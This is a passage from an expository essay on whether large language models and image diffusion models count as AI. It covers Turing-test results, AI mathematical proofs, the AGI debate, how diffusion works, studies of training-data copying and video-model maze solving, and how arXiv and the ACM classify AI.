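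In a 2025 run of the test, ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, an LLM that judges picked as the human 21% of the time. Yet GPT-4o could translate a letter or find the fault in a computer program, and ELIZA could do neither. A capable system can therefore fail by sounding like a machine. A weak one can also do well if it gives judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. The chatbot Eugene Goostman, which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus mention in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, did this by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

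GPT-4.5's success is still good evidence that it could use language, because it had to respond sensibly to whatever strangers chose to say. Tasks with answers that are right or wrong regardless of how human they sound provide better evidence of abilities beyond language use.

### The tasks of 1955

The Dartmouth proposal aimed to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. LLMs have done best at using language and solving those problems.

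LLMs are better at some languages than others. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, observe that about 80% of online content is in ten languages, while people speak more than 7,000. An LLM that writes excellent English may be poor at a language with little written text. But the proposers asked only how to program a computer to use *a* language, and LLMs can use many.

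The clearest examples of problems once reserved for humans come from mathematics. In a blog post, "The Exponential Time Refutation", Lance Fortnow reported that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 (Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the hypothesis in 1999.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle that 许 (2026) explains with switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 1 on, or switch 4 off, or switch 7 on", and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The problem is to find a setting that satisfies every rule, or to show that there is none. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each further switch doubles the number. Researchers had found shortcuts that cut the number of steps for n switches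 from 2ⁿ to about 1.31ⁿ. Under the hypothesis, no shortcut could reduce the base below some fixed number greater than 1.

The new algorithm has no such floor. Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, gives its running time as roughly

exp(n / √log n)

Taken literally, this means multiplying the work by exp(1/√log n) for each switch. That factor is about 1.31 for a million switches and 1.21 for a trillion, and it keeps falling towards 1. The algorithm won't speed up scheduling software soon, but it overturned an assumption that researchers had built on for almost thirty years.

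The proof-checking program Lean verified OpenAI's proof, but Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable. According to 许, Ryan Williams of MIT recruited him and Paturi to help understand the result, and the group prepared a clearer version before publication. They worked without pay or a confidentiality agreement.

In May, an internal OpenAI model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Suppose you draw dots on a sheet of paper and count the pairs that are exactly one inch apart. Erdős thought that, however you arranged the dots, the number of such pairs could grow only very slightly faster than the number of dots. Daniel Litt, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Scientific American's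 *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes how OpenAI's model later settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern how fluids move, can break down.

### Are the solutions new?

Some critics reply that the models only recombine what people have already written. Quattrociocchi and colleagues made this argument in early 2026 about solutions to other Erdős problems, and added that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. The second point doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize.

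In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the model that refuted Erdős's conjecture had not invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thought people had probably made little progress on the conjecture because they believed it was true. A later AI proof in graph theory also used few new ideas, according to Scientific American.

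Other results went further. In 2016 Henry Yuen studied how fast the chance of winning falls when two players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. He proved one rate and left open whether the true rate was much faster. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof of the faster rate starts where his paper stopped but overcomes the limits of his strategy. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem without much success.

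Critics often complain that LLMs only interpolate (estimate between known cases) rather than extrapolate (go beyond them). If you know a child's height at five and seven, guessing it at six is interpolation and guessing it at forty is extrapolation. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks there are strong theoretical reasons to believe that LLMs only interpolate, but adds that people mostly interpolate too, even in science.

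Another contributor doubts that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation works for LLMs at all, because describing a piece of text takes many numbers. Suppose a new text has a 1% chance of falling outside the range of the training data on each of 1,000 independent measures. Its chance of staying inside the range on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so almost every new text would count as extrapolation.

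Published successes also don't show how often the models fail. When OpenAI released ten proofs in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. The failure rate matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the models, but it matters less for the task test, because human mathematicians also fail at most of the famous problems they try.

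### Abstraction and self-improvement

LLMs show some ability to form abstractions. Given three invented words, each paired with its reverse, a model can infer the pattern and reverse a fourth without any change to its weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) counts such learning within a conversation, systematic generalisation and multi-step reasoning as "functional understanding in bounded domains". It also lists what the models lack, including a body and the ability to keep learning after training.

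That last gap makes self-improvement the weakest of the four. In reinforcement learning, a model improves through its own attempts, much as Arthur Samuel's checkers program did by playing itself. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger worry that training AI on text from other AI will amplify its errors. The risk is smaller when a program checks each answer, because training can then reward only correct ones. But people usually decide what a model will practise and when training stops, and its weights stay fixed while the public uses it. The proposers, who hoped for machines that would improve themselves, would probably have considered this a partial success.

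### Familiar puzzles with a few words changed

A system that can refute a famous hypothesis may still fail at something easy. An older ChatGPT failed on Thomas Haigh's altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, and researchers have found similar weaknesses in some newer systems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical models that stayed accurate even when the question lacked important information, but became unstable when the question was changed slightly. A correct diagnosis made without seeing the scan should arouse suspicion, whether it comes from a doctor or a model. A contributor to Leiter Reports described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked the models of early 2026 to draw a possum and label its parts. They drew the animal well, but the label "ear" might point to a foot. Another contributor blamed the way developers had joined separate language and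 image systems, and expected them to fix the problem within three years.

People call this unevenness "jagged intelligence", which is also the title of a *Yale Review* essay on LLMs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to two well-known papers that concluded from models' failures on particular puzzles that they lacked a whole ability. One tested whether models could work out what other people believe, and the other gave them larger and larger logic puzzles. The inference is valid only if an ability is all or nothing, but human abilities come in degrees.

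The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows another difficulty. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and fifteen need 32,767. Someone who made a mistake while writing out all 32,767 might still understand the method perfectly.

ChatGPT's failures on Haigh's puzzles are harder to excuse, because the puzzles were no longer than the standard version and ChatGPT only had to notice what had changed. These failures show that a right answer to the standard version was poor evidence of reasoning. New mathematical proofs are better evidence, since the model could not have found the finished proof in its training data.

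### Skill and intelligence

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave critics a more general argument. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises him as arguing that performance tests measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data even if the system has no general ability to reason. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Two programs that play a new board game equally well have the same skill. But if they started with the same knowledge, and one learned it from 20 games and the other from 20 million, the first is more intelligent by his definition.

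François Chollet designed a set of puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved about 76%, but it had trained on some of the publicly available puzzles, so its score may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles.

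The philosopher Eddy Chen and three colleagues at San Diego responded to a similar complaint about how much data LLMs need. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that a chess master who takes ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who takes a year. This is true as a statement about skill, but Chollet could agree and still think that the faster learner was more intelligent.

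His distinction is a serious problem for anyone who infers intelligence from test scores. It does not affect the task test, because that test concerns skill. Minsky's definition does not limit how many examples a machine may use, and Deep Blue did not learn chess efficiently either.

### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that LLMs have general intelligence, a much stronger claim than that LLMs are AI. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

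Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever would best explain the evidence. We infer that other people are intelligent from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. LLMs now converse, pass professional examinations, write working programs and carry skills from one subject to another. Chen and colleagues conclude that we should apply the same standard to LLMs and infer that they are intelligent too.

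In the university's summary of the article, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several subjects. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues thought the best LLMs had reached the first two. That autumn's results in mathematics arguably belong in the third, at least for that subject.

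They also anticipate several objections:

- *LLMs have no bodies.* Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence.
- *LLMs don't set their own goals.* They compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when someone asks.
- *LLMs lack a model of the world.* They hold that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
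- *LLMs make things up.* So do people, who have false memories and often state them with confidence.

Philosophers who discussed the article on Daily Nous thought some of these replies needed more argument. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of bias towards humans for including tasks that involve movement. Will Conner objected that Hawking had a body and pursued goals of his own. He added that some people think a body matters because a generally intelligent system must respond to feedback from its surroundings. Another reader thought a professor can usually tell you where their knowledge runs out, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. These are good reasons to want a fuller argument for general intelligence, but none shows that a chess program or an LLM is not AI.

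### Can behaviour be enough?

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, raised a deeper objection on Daily Nous. In principle, a machine could look up its replies in a table that lists every possible typed conversation, with a sensible reply to each. It would behave perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table would be enormous, because even 50 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10²⁰⁰ sequences, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant because he is arguing about the concept of intelligence.

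He is right that intelligent behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But Chen and colleagues ask what best explains the behaviour of real machines, and a table too large to fit in the universe cannot be the explanation. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that their case assumes a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. They allow that "no single test is definitive", which weakens this criticism.

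Maudlin's second argument is better. We normally judge whether fruit is real by glancing at it, but we would look more carefully if we knew people had been making convincing imitations. Similarly, because LLMs are trained on human writing, human-sounding text from an LLM is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same text from a person. This is a good reason to discount small talk, but a much weaker reason to discount the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because there was no human refutation to imitate.

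In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci expands on his objection that engineers designed LLMs and that token prediction already explains what they do. But GPT-3, which struggled with long multiplication, and the models that now prove new theorems all predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain the difference between them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar behaviour can have different causes. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people, and the pigeons could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. Few people would conclude that pigeons reason flexibly about humans. In a more recent study, LLMs often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. That difference would matter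 to a newspaper editor even if the average ratings matched.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger consider it a category error to compare AI with human intelligence. They regard human intelligence as social, embodied and collective, since even great scientists depend on a shared language, on their institutions and on one another. The work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis partly supports them, because a group of people had to turn the AI's proof into something others could read. But we also call individual people intelligent, and we can reasonably compare an LLM with one person on a particular task. Their main target was the claim that AI has surpassed humanity, and their account makes that claim harder to defend.

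### Doubting AGI without denying AI

Part of the dispute comes from the name AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", as if the second phrase had no history of its own. Quattrociocchi and colleagues trace that history to definitions such as one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007, which scores an agent by adding up

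2^(−complexity of the environment) × expected reward in that environment

over every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Nobody can calculate the full score, but the formula shows how broad the original idea was. An agent has to do well in environments that its makers did not choose, and passing a long list of examinations is not the same achievement.

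Many AI researchers have doubted that current methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). TechSpot reports that 76% thought adding more computing power and data to current AI models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. According to The Decoder, 67% of the respondents worked in universities and 53% were in North America. The report's panel of 24 researchers identified gaps in long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for past events.

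The survey came out in March 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026, and its respondents might answer differently now. Its question was also about scaling up current methods, so someone who expected AGI to come from a new method could still have answered "very unlikely".

Whatever their views on AGI, the respondents answered a question that already described the current systems as AI. The published critics use the word the same way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that AGI has arrived, but they call LLMs "current AI systems" and consider them powerful tools.

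## Image diffusion models

Much of the case for calling LLMs AI is that one model can do many different tasks, such as translating a letter, writing a program and proving a theorem. An image diffusion model usually only makes pictures. Someone could accept every argument for counting LLMs as AI and still think an image generator is more like a camera than a chess program.

### Removing noise in steps

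To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. Developers make a training example by mixing each number in a clean image with random noise:

x_t = a·x_0 + b·noise

Here x_0 is the clean number, x_t is the noisy one, and a and b set the proportions. Because a² + b² = 1, b rises towards 1 as a falls towards 0. As the noise increases, the picture goes from looking almost untouched to looking like television static.

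Suppose a is 0.8, b is 0.6, the clean number is 2 and the noise is −0.5. The noisy number is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 1.3. The network receives 1.3, together with the rest of the noisy grid and the noise level, and estimates the noise. If its estimate is −0.4, it is off by 0.1, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average square of such errors. Rearranging the formula turns the noise estimate into an estimate of the clean number:

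(1.3 − 0.6 × (−0.4)) / 0.8 = 1.925

This is close to the true value of 2. The network couldn't get this close from 1.3 alone, but it also uses the surrounding numbers. For example, a bright dot in the middle of a smooth dark patch is probably noise.

The software makes a new picture in small steps because a single jump from pure noise would produce a blur. Almost any picture could lie behind the noise, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average of them all. The system in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps. With its settings, one step changes the number in the example above only from 1.3 to about 1.306, and the software then adds a little fresh noise. Later systems need far fewer steps.

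Text can steer this process through attention, the same operation that moves information between tokens in an LLM. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used public model released in 2022, a separate network turns the prompt into vectors, and the denoising network mixes information from them into each region of the picture at every step. The software usually also makes a second noise estimate without the prompt and multiplies the difference between the two estimates by a setting, with 7.5 being typical. If the estimate is −0.4 with the prompt and −0.3 without it, the result is −0.3 + 7.5 × (−0.1) = −1.05.

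### From statistical physics to Stable Diffusion

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, proposed gradually destroying the structure in a set of data, then training a model to reverse the process. They borrowed the idea from statistical physics, where diffusion destroys structure, as when a drop of ink spreads through water until its shape is gone. A mathematical result from 1949 made the method practical by showing that if each forward step is small enough, the step that reverses it has the same simple form. The model therefore only has to learn many small corrections. The researchers tried the method on handwritten digits, photographs of tree bark and other small images.

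Five years later, Ho and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could produce high-quality samples. Their own models produced convincing pictures of faces, bedrooms and churches, partly because they simplified the training objective. The strict version, derived from probability theory, gives extra weight to removing very faint noise, whereas theirs treated all noise levels alike. The change cut the score from 13.51 to 3.17 on a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better. It also made the model slightly worse at assigning probabilities to real images.

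Over the next two years, diffusion largely displaced the previous leading method, which trained one network to make images and another to spot the fakes. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion among the image generators that use diffusion.

This history gives a mixed result on the descent test, though less mixed than the history of IBM's speech recogniser. The central idea came from physics, but Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues presented it at a machine learning conference as an answer to "a central problem in machine learning". They also used multilayer perceptrons, which descend from Rosenblatt's machine, to learn the reverse steps. Minimax also came from outside AI, in game theory, and is still counted as an AI method.

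### Three people in a botanical garden

Computers were drawing pictures under the name of AI long before diffusion models. Harold Cohen, an established British painter, spent two years at Stanford's AI laboratory and developed a drawing program called AARON, which London's Tate Gallery exhibited in 1983, according to the Computer History Museum's *Can Computers Create?*. AI researchers welcomed AARON. Cohen's *What is an Image?*, a paper for their 1979 international conference, presented the program as a model of drawing as a rule-based activity, and the American AI association invited him to speak at its 1988 conference.

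*How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden* (Cohen, 1988) explains how the program AARON worked. Its rules specified that a person has a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, and that a plant has a trunk, branches and clusters of leaves. Other rules covered typical proportions, the positions of the joints and how far each joint bends. AARON chose a type of scene, which could include up to four trees, and decided at random when its rules didn't favor one option. For each figure, it first built an invisible core, like a thick stick figure, then drew a line around it, correcting the line as it went. The line followed the core more closely for a hand than for a thigh.

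A modern diffusion model given the title of Cohen's talk as a prompt would probably produce a detailed colour picture within a minute. AARON had no way of accepting instructions. It drew only what its rules covered, which did not include cubes.

AARON had an explicit plan of the body but hardly any information about appearance. Cohen remarked that telling it a kangaroo looks a bit like a rat would be pointless, because "it has never looked at anything". A diffusion model's training pictures, by contrast, provide a great deal of information about how skin, cloth and leaves look in different kinds of light. But nobody gives the model a rule about how many fingers a hand has or how a branch grows, so it can learn about structure only from how things look in the pictures.

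AARON and image diffusion models make different mistakes. The Yale Review points out that an AARON figure would never have nine fingers on a hand, as one by Midjourney might, because Cohen had programmed five. But people in AARON's early garden scenes often stood on each other's feet, because the program placed them on the flat page without properly working out where they stood on the ground.

AARON qualifies as AI and a diffusion model does not if AI requires explicit knowledge, and the reverse is true if AI requires learning from data. Both qualify if AI means doing tasks for which a person would need intelligence, such as composing such a scene.

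To make a picture of three people in a garden, AARON and a diffusion model have to settle where the people stand, what they are doing and which leaves hide them, which is a large part of what takes thought when a person draws the scene. A camera settles none of this, because it needs the people and the garden in front of it. That difference matters because a critic might object that this version of the test would also admit a camera, which produces a likeness that would take a painter great skill. Cohen excluded photography from his own research for a related reason, calling it "knowledge-free" because a camera needs no information about what is in front of it.

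### No goals, no reasoning, only pastiche

A diffusion model has no goals in any ordinary sense. Its network estimates the noise in an image, and a fixed routine subtracts some of it. Image generators therefore fit poorly with Russell and Norvig's preferred definition, in which an AI system takes the action with the best expected outcome. Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON fits no better, since by his account it did little more than enact the knowledge he had given it.

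Another objection is that diffusion models don't reason. The Logic Theorist derived each line of a proof from earlier lines, while a diffusion model only adjusts a grid of numbers. AARON is a less helpful precedent for answering this objection, because it planned a figure before drawing it.

Haigh adds that image generators only recombine what people have already made. In Communications of the ACM, he contrasts them with video games, which render scenes from physical models. He says generators work by "pastiching other images" and have trouble with hands because they lack an underlying physics model. This is the visual counterpart of the "stochastic parrots" argument about LLMs. Researchers can test both parts by looking for copies of training images in the output and for a representation of the scene inside the network.

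### How much do they copy?

Nasr and colleagues searched the output of Stable Diffusion, which had trained on 160 million images, for copies of its training images. They chose the 350,000 images with the most duplicates in the training data and used each one's caption as a prompt 500 times, generating 175 million pictures. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they looked for prompts where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. By a strict measure of the difference between two images, 94 training images had reappeared almost exactly, or about one for every 3,700 captions. They also checked by eye, which brought the total to a little over 100. Most were photographs of people, and many of the rest were products or logos.

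Google's Imagen copied more than Stable Diffusion did. It produced 23 copied images from just 1,000 captions. A separate search found three copies of unusual images that appeared only once in its training data, while the same kind of search found none in Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller data set.

Removing duplicates does not fully solve the problem. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from later systems, including some whose developers had removed duplicates. Some copies were largely intact but varied in places, which makes them harder to detect.

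These results show that diffusion models sometimes copy, but copying can't explain most of what they produce. Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights, or between five and six for each training image, while a single image at its usual size consists of 786,432 numbers. The model therefore could not have stored more than a small fraction of its training images whole. The searches also focused on cases where copying was most likely. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods relied on help such as captions or access to the training data.

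However, a low rate of whole-image copying doesn't show that the remaining pictures are original. The test Nasr and colleagues used would not have flagged a picture as a copy if it combined a sky from one photograph with a face from another.

### New pictures from old patches

In theory, a perfectly trained diffusion model would only reproduce its training images. Suppose there are just two, and one dot has the value 2 in the first and −2 in the second. At a noisy stage, with a = 0.28 and b = 0.96, the dot might have the value 0.5. Based on this dot alone, Bayes' rule gives the first image a probability of 65%, so the network's best estimate would pull the dot towards 2. That makes the first image even more likely, which strengthens the pull. By the time a is 0.8 and the dot has reached 1.3, the probability of the first image is over 99.99%, and the process ends at that image.

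Any originality must therefore come from the network's failure to reach the theoretical optimum. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how this failure can produce sensible pictures. The paper studies convolutional networks, which apply the same small calculation all over an image. At each step, the network adjusts each pixel using only its neighbourhood, with little or no account of where in the image that neighbourhood is. Each patch of the new picture therefore moves towards a patch of some training image, but different patches can move towards different images.

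Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has a training set of one all-black image and one all-white image. A perfect model could produce only those two images, but a model that works from three-by-three patches can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. There are an enormous number of these patterns, which Kamb and Ganguli call patch mosaics.

The theory yields formulas that need hardly any training beyond setting the patch size at each stage. On four collections of small images, the formulas typically accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in the output of real networks given the same starting noise. They also predicted mistakes such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs there are already.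 This explains such mistakes more precisely than the networks' lack of a physics model does.

The theory is stronger evidence of pastiche than the searches for copies are, at least for small convolutional networks. Most large image generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. For a network with attention, the formulas accounted for only about 77% of the variation, though a theory of pure copying accounted for just 48%. The network often seemed to form a recognisable object out of the mosaic.

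Even if recombination explained everything image generators produce, it would not exclude them from AI. The Logic Theorist recombined axioms and AARON recombined the parts of bodies and plants that Cohen had described, yet both count as AI.

### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion internally represents anything like a scene when it generates a picture. They used much the same method as the researchers who found a representation of the board inside an Othello model. They trained simple probes to read from Stable Diffusion's internal activity which parts of the picture belonged to the main object and how far away each part appeared to be. The version they studied had been trained on images and captions, without depth measurements.

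The probe's outline of the main object scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), compared with at most 0.30 for an untrained network. Probes could detect the main object's outline at the second of 15 denoising steps and the layout of a hotel room by the fifth, when the picture still looked like noise. An ordinary depth-estimating program could not make out the same room until step 11.

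Chen and colleagues then altered the model's internal activity during the first five steps until the probe indicated a different position for the object, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The object in the finished picture tended to move to the new position. Its outline matched the intended one with a typical score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 without the change. A similar experiment altered the depth of the scene.

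The network therefore represents some of a scene's layout and uses it to make the picture, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it only matches surface patterns. Depth was also clearer in the attention layers than in the convolutional ones, which may help explain why the patch theory fits attention networks less well. But the evidence is limited because other AI programs supplied the "correct" depths and outlines, and Chen and colleagues left out visibly corrupted pictures. The rough layout also contains much less than the physical model in a video game, and it doesn't include the number of fingers on a hand.

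### Solving mazes by making a video

A video gives a model more opportunity to solve a problem in stages than a still picture does. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one without crossing the walls. Nobody had trained it specifically for such tasks. Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, it solved 78% of them, while Veo 2, from about half a year earlier, solved 14%. Veo 3 also completed symmetrical patterns and traced the edges of objects, though specialised programs were still better at tasks such as edge tracing.

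An LLM rewrites Veo's prompts before they reach the video model, so some of the answers may have come from the LLM. Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For the mazes, they checked that a leading LLM could not reliably find the route from the image alone.

They suggested that the model reasons from frame to frame, as an LLM does when it writes out its steps. But a video diffusion model works on all the frames at once, and in later experiments *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) found evidence that the reasoning happens over the denoising steps instead.

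Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, observed this in two public models, using mazes in which an elf has to reach a gift without falling into a lake. At each denoising step, they converted the model's current estimate into a rough video and traced the elf's route. In small mazes, the route after five of one model's 40 steps was already a 93% match to the final route on their measure, and the remaining steps mainly sharpened the picture. This resembles how Claude chose the word "rabbit" before writing the line that led up to it. But the plan isn't always final, as *Demystifying Video Reasoning* also reports models correcting their own errors along the way.

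The models failed abruptly once the route reached about 12 moves. *Memento* (2026) explains that problems with many stages are hard for these models because they determine all the stages together, so they can't work out a later stage from the finished result of an earlier one. LLMs get around a similar limit by writing intermediate results. Newman and colleagues found a visual equivalent, using the last frame of one video as the first frame of the next. By combining this with a program that discarded unpromising routes early, they raised the success rate on long mazes from 7% to 67%. Part of the improvement came from that program, which had the positions of the lakes and the gift.

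Newer video generators can also learn from examples in the prompt. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini Omni 1.1 had to scramble an image's colours according to an invented rule. When the model had only a written statement of the rule, its results were usually worse than leaving the image unchanged. Adding one example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 prompt arrangements tested. Examples helped less consistently with reasoning puzzles. Commercial video generators may combine several methods, so the results are better evidence about video generators in general than about diffusion.

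The claim that diffusion models cannot reason is therefore too strong, unless reasoning must consist of explicit statements. Finding a legal route through an unfamiliar maze is a small example of the problems AI programs have long solved by search. But the evidence comes from video models, so it does not show that every image generator has the same ability.

### Text from noise, and pictures from tokens

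The Yale Review mistakenly describes image generators such as Midjourney as LLMs. Midjourney used diffusion, although the distinction between the two methods is less clear than it was.

Diffusion has been applied to more than images from the start. In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also trained a model on strings of zeros with a one in every fifth place. They added noise by flipping digits at random, and the model learned to restore the pattern. Text diffusion models often use blanks as the noise. During training, the software hides some of the words in a sentence such as "the cat chased the dog", and the model learns to fill them in. To write something new, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few words per round, in any order. In 2025, Shen Nie and colleagues trained a model of this kind, LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, and it performed about as well as a conventional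 LLM of similar size.

The two methods are also related mathematically. Ho and colleagues described diffusion as a generalisation of the way language models produce text one piece at a time. If the "noise" blanks out a sentence one word at a time, starting from the end, then reversing the process means writing the sentence one word at a time from the beginning, as an ordinary LLM does.

Language models can make pictures too. Developers train a separate network to turn an image into a grid of tokens, each chosen from a fixed set, much like words from a vocabulary. An LLM-style transformer can then predict the tokens one after another, and the separate network turns them back into a picture. OpenAI's first DALL-E, announced in 2021, worked this way and represented each picture as 1,024 tokens.

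Many products now combine diffusion with language processing. Stable Diffusion depends on a network that processes language, and an LLM rewrites the prompts for Veo. Bender avoids having to separate the two methods by grouping systems according to their output, and calls programs that produce images, video or text "synthetic media generating machines".

The method still matters to engineers because it affects a system's speed and the mistakes it is likely to make, but it is a poor way to decide what counts as AI. A rule that admitted LLMs because they predict tokens in order, and excluded diffusion models because they remove noise, would separate LLaDA from a chatbot that gives similar answers. OpenAI switched its image generators from tokens to diffusion with DALL-E 2 in 2022, then in 2025 built one into GPT-4o that it described as producing images piece by piece again. The rule would count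 the company's 2021 and 2025 generators as AI but not the 2022 one, although all three turn written descriptions into pictures.

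## How research indexes and governments draw the line

Research indexes have to classify each paper, and laws have to specify which products they cover, so both require a clearer definition of AI than researchers need. Their definitions mostly include LLMs and image generators. The definitions differ more on older and simpler programs, sometimes within a single document.

### arXiv's category for AI

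Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive. According to its scope note, arXiv's Artificial Intelligence category covers "all areas of AI except" vision, robotics, machine learning, multiagent systems (programs that interact with one another), and computation and language, which have their own categories. The remaining topics are close to the syllabus of a 1970s textbook, and the note specifically lists expert systems, theorem proving, knowledge representation, planning, and reasoning under uncertainty.

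Authors choose a main arXiv category for each paper and can also list it under others, though the site's moderators can overrule them. The table shows the categories of six landmark papers, including OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3 and the paper by Robin Rombach and colleagues that led to Stable Diffusion.

| Paper | Main category | Also listed under |
|---|---|---|
| *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) | Computation and Language | Machine Learning |
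| GPT-3 (2020) | Computation and Language | None |
| Ouyang and colleagues on human feedback (2022) | Computation and Language | Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning |
| Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues on diffusion (2015) | Machine Learning | Categories in statistics, physics and biology |
| Ho and colleagues on diffusion (2020) | Machine Learning | A category in statistics |
| Rombach and colleagues on Stable Diffusion's method (2021) | Computer Vision | None |

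Only one of the six papers is listed under Artificial Intelligence, and only as a secondary category. The category's scope note treats vision, machine learning and language as areas of AI even though it sends them to other categories, so the listings are weak evidence that the people who built these systems don't consider them AI. The note also excludes robotics, and few people would conclude from this that a robot that plans its own route is not AI. Separate categories are useful because researchers post so many papers that a single list would overwhelm anyone who follows one speciality.

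The category doesn't exclude neural networks either. In 2017 DeepMind filed its paper on AlphaZero, which combined a neural network with search and learned chess by playing itself, under Artificial Intelligence. A paper's subject seems to matter more than its method, since AlphaZero was filed where chess programs usually are and GPT-3 was filed with other language programs.

### The ACM moves machine learning

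The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has a classification that authors use to label their papers. In the 1998 version, AI was a heading with about a dozen branches, including learning and natural language processing. Learning included "connectionism and neural nets", and natural language processing listed machine translation, speech recognition and language models. Neural nets also appeared under a separate heading for pattern recognition, reflecting the old division between the two communities.

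The ACM replaced this system in 2012. Machine learning is now a heading beside artificial intelligence, and both come under "computing methodologies". Neural networks are under machine learning, while natural language processing and computer vision are under AI. The ACM moved neural networks out of the AI category in the same year that AlexNet won the ImageNet competition and started the boom that made neural networks and AI almost synonymous.

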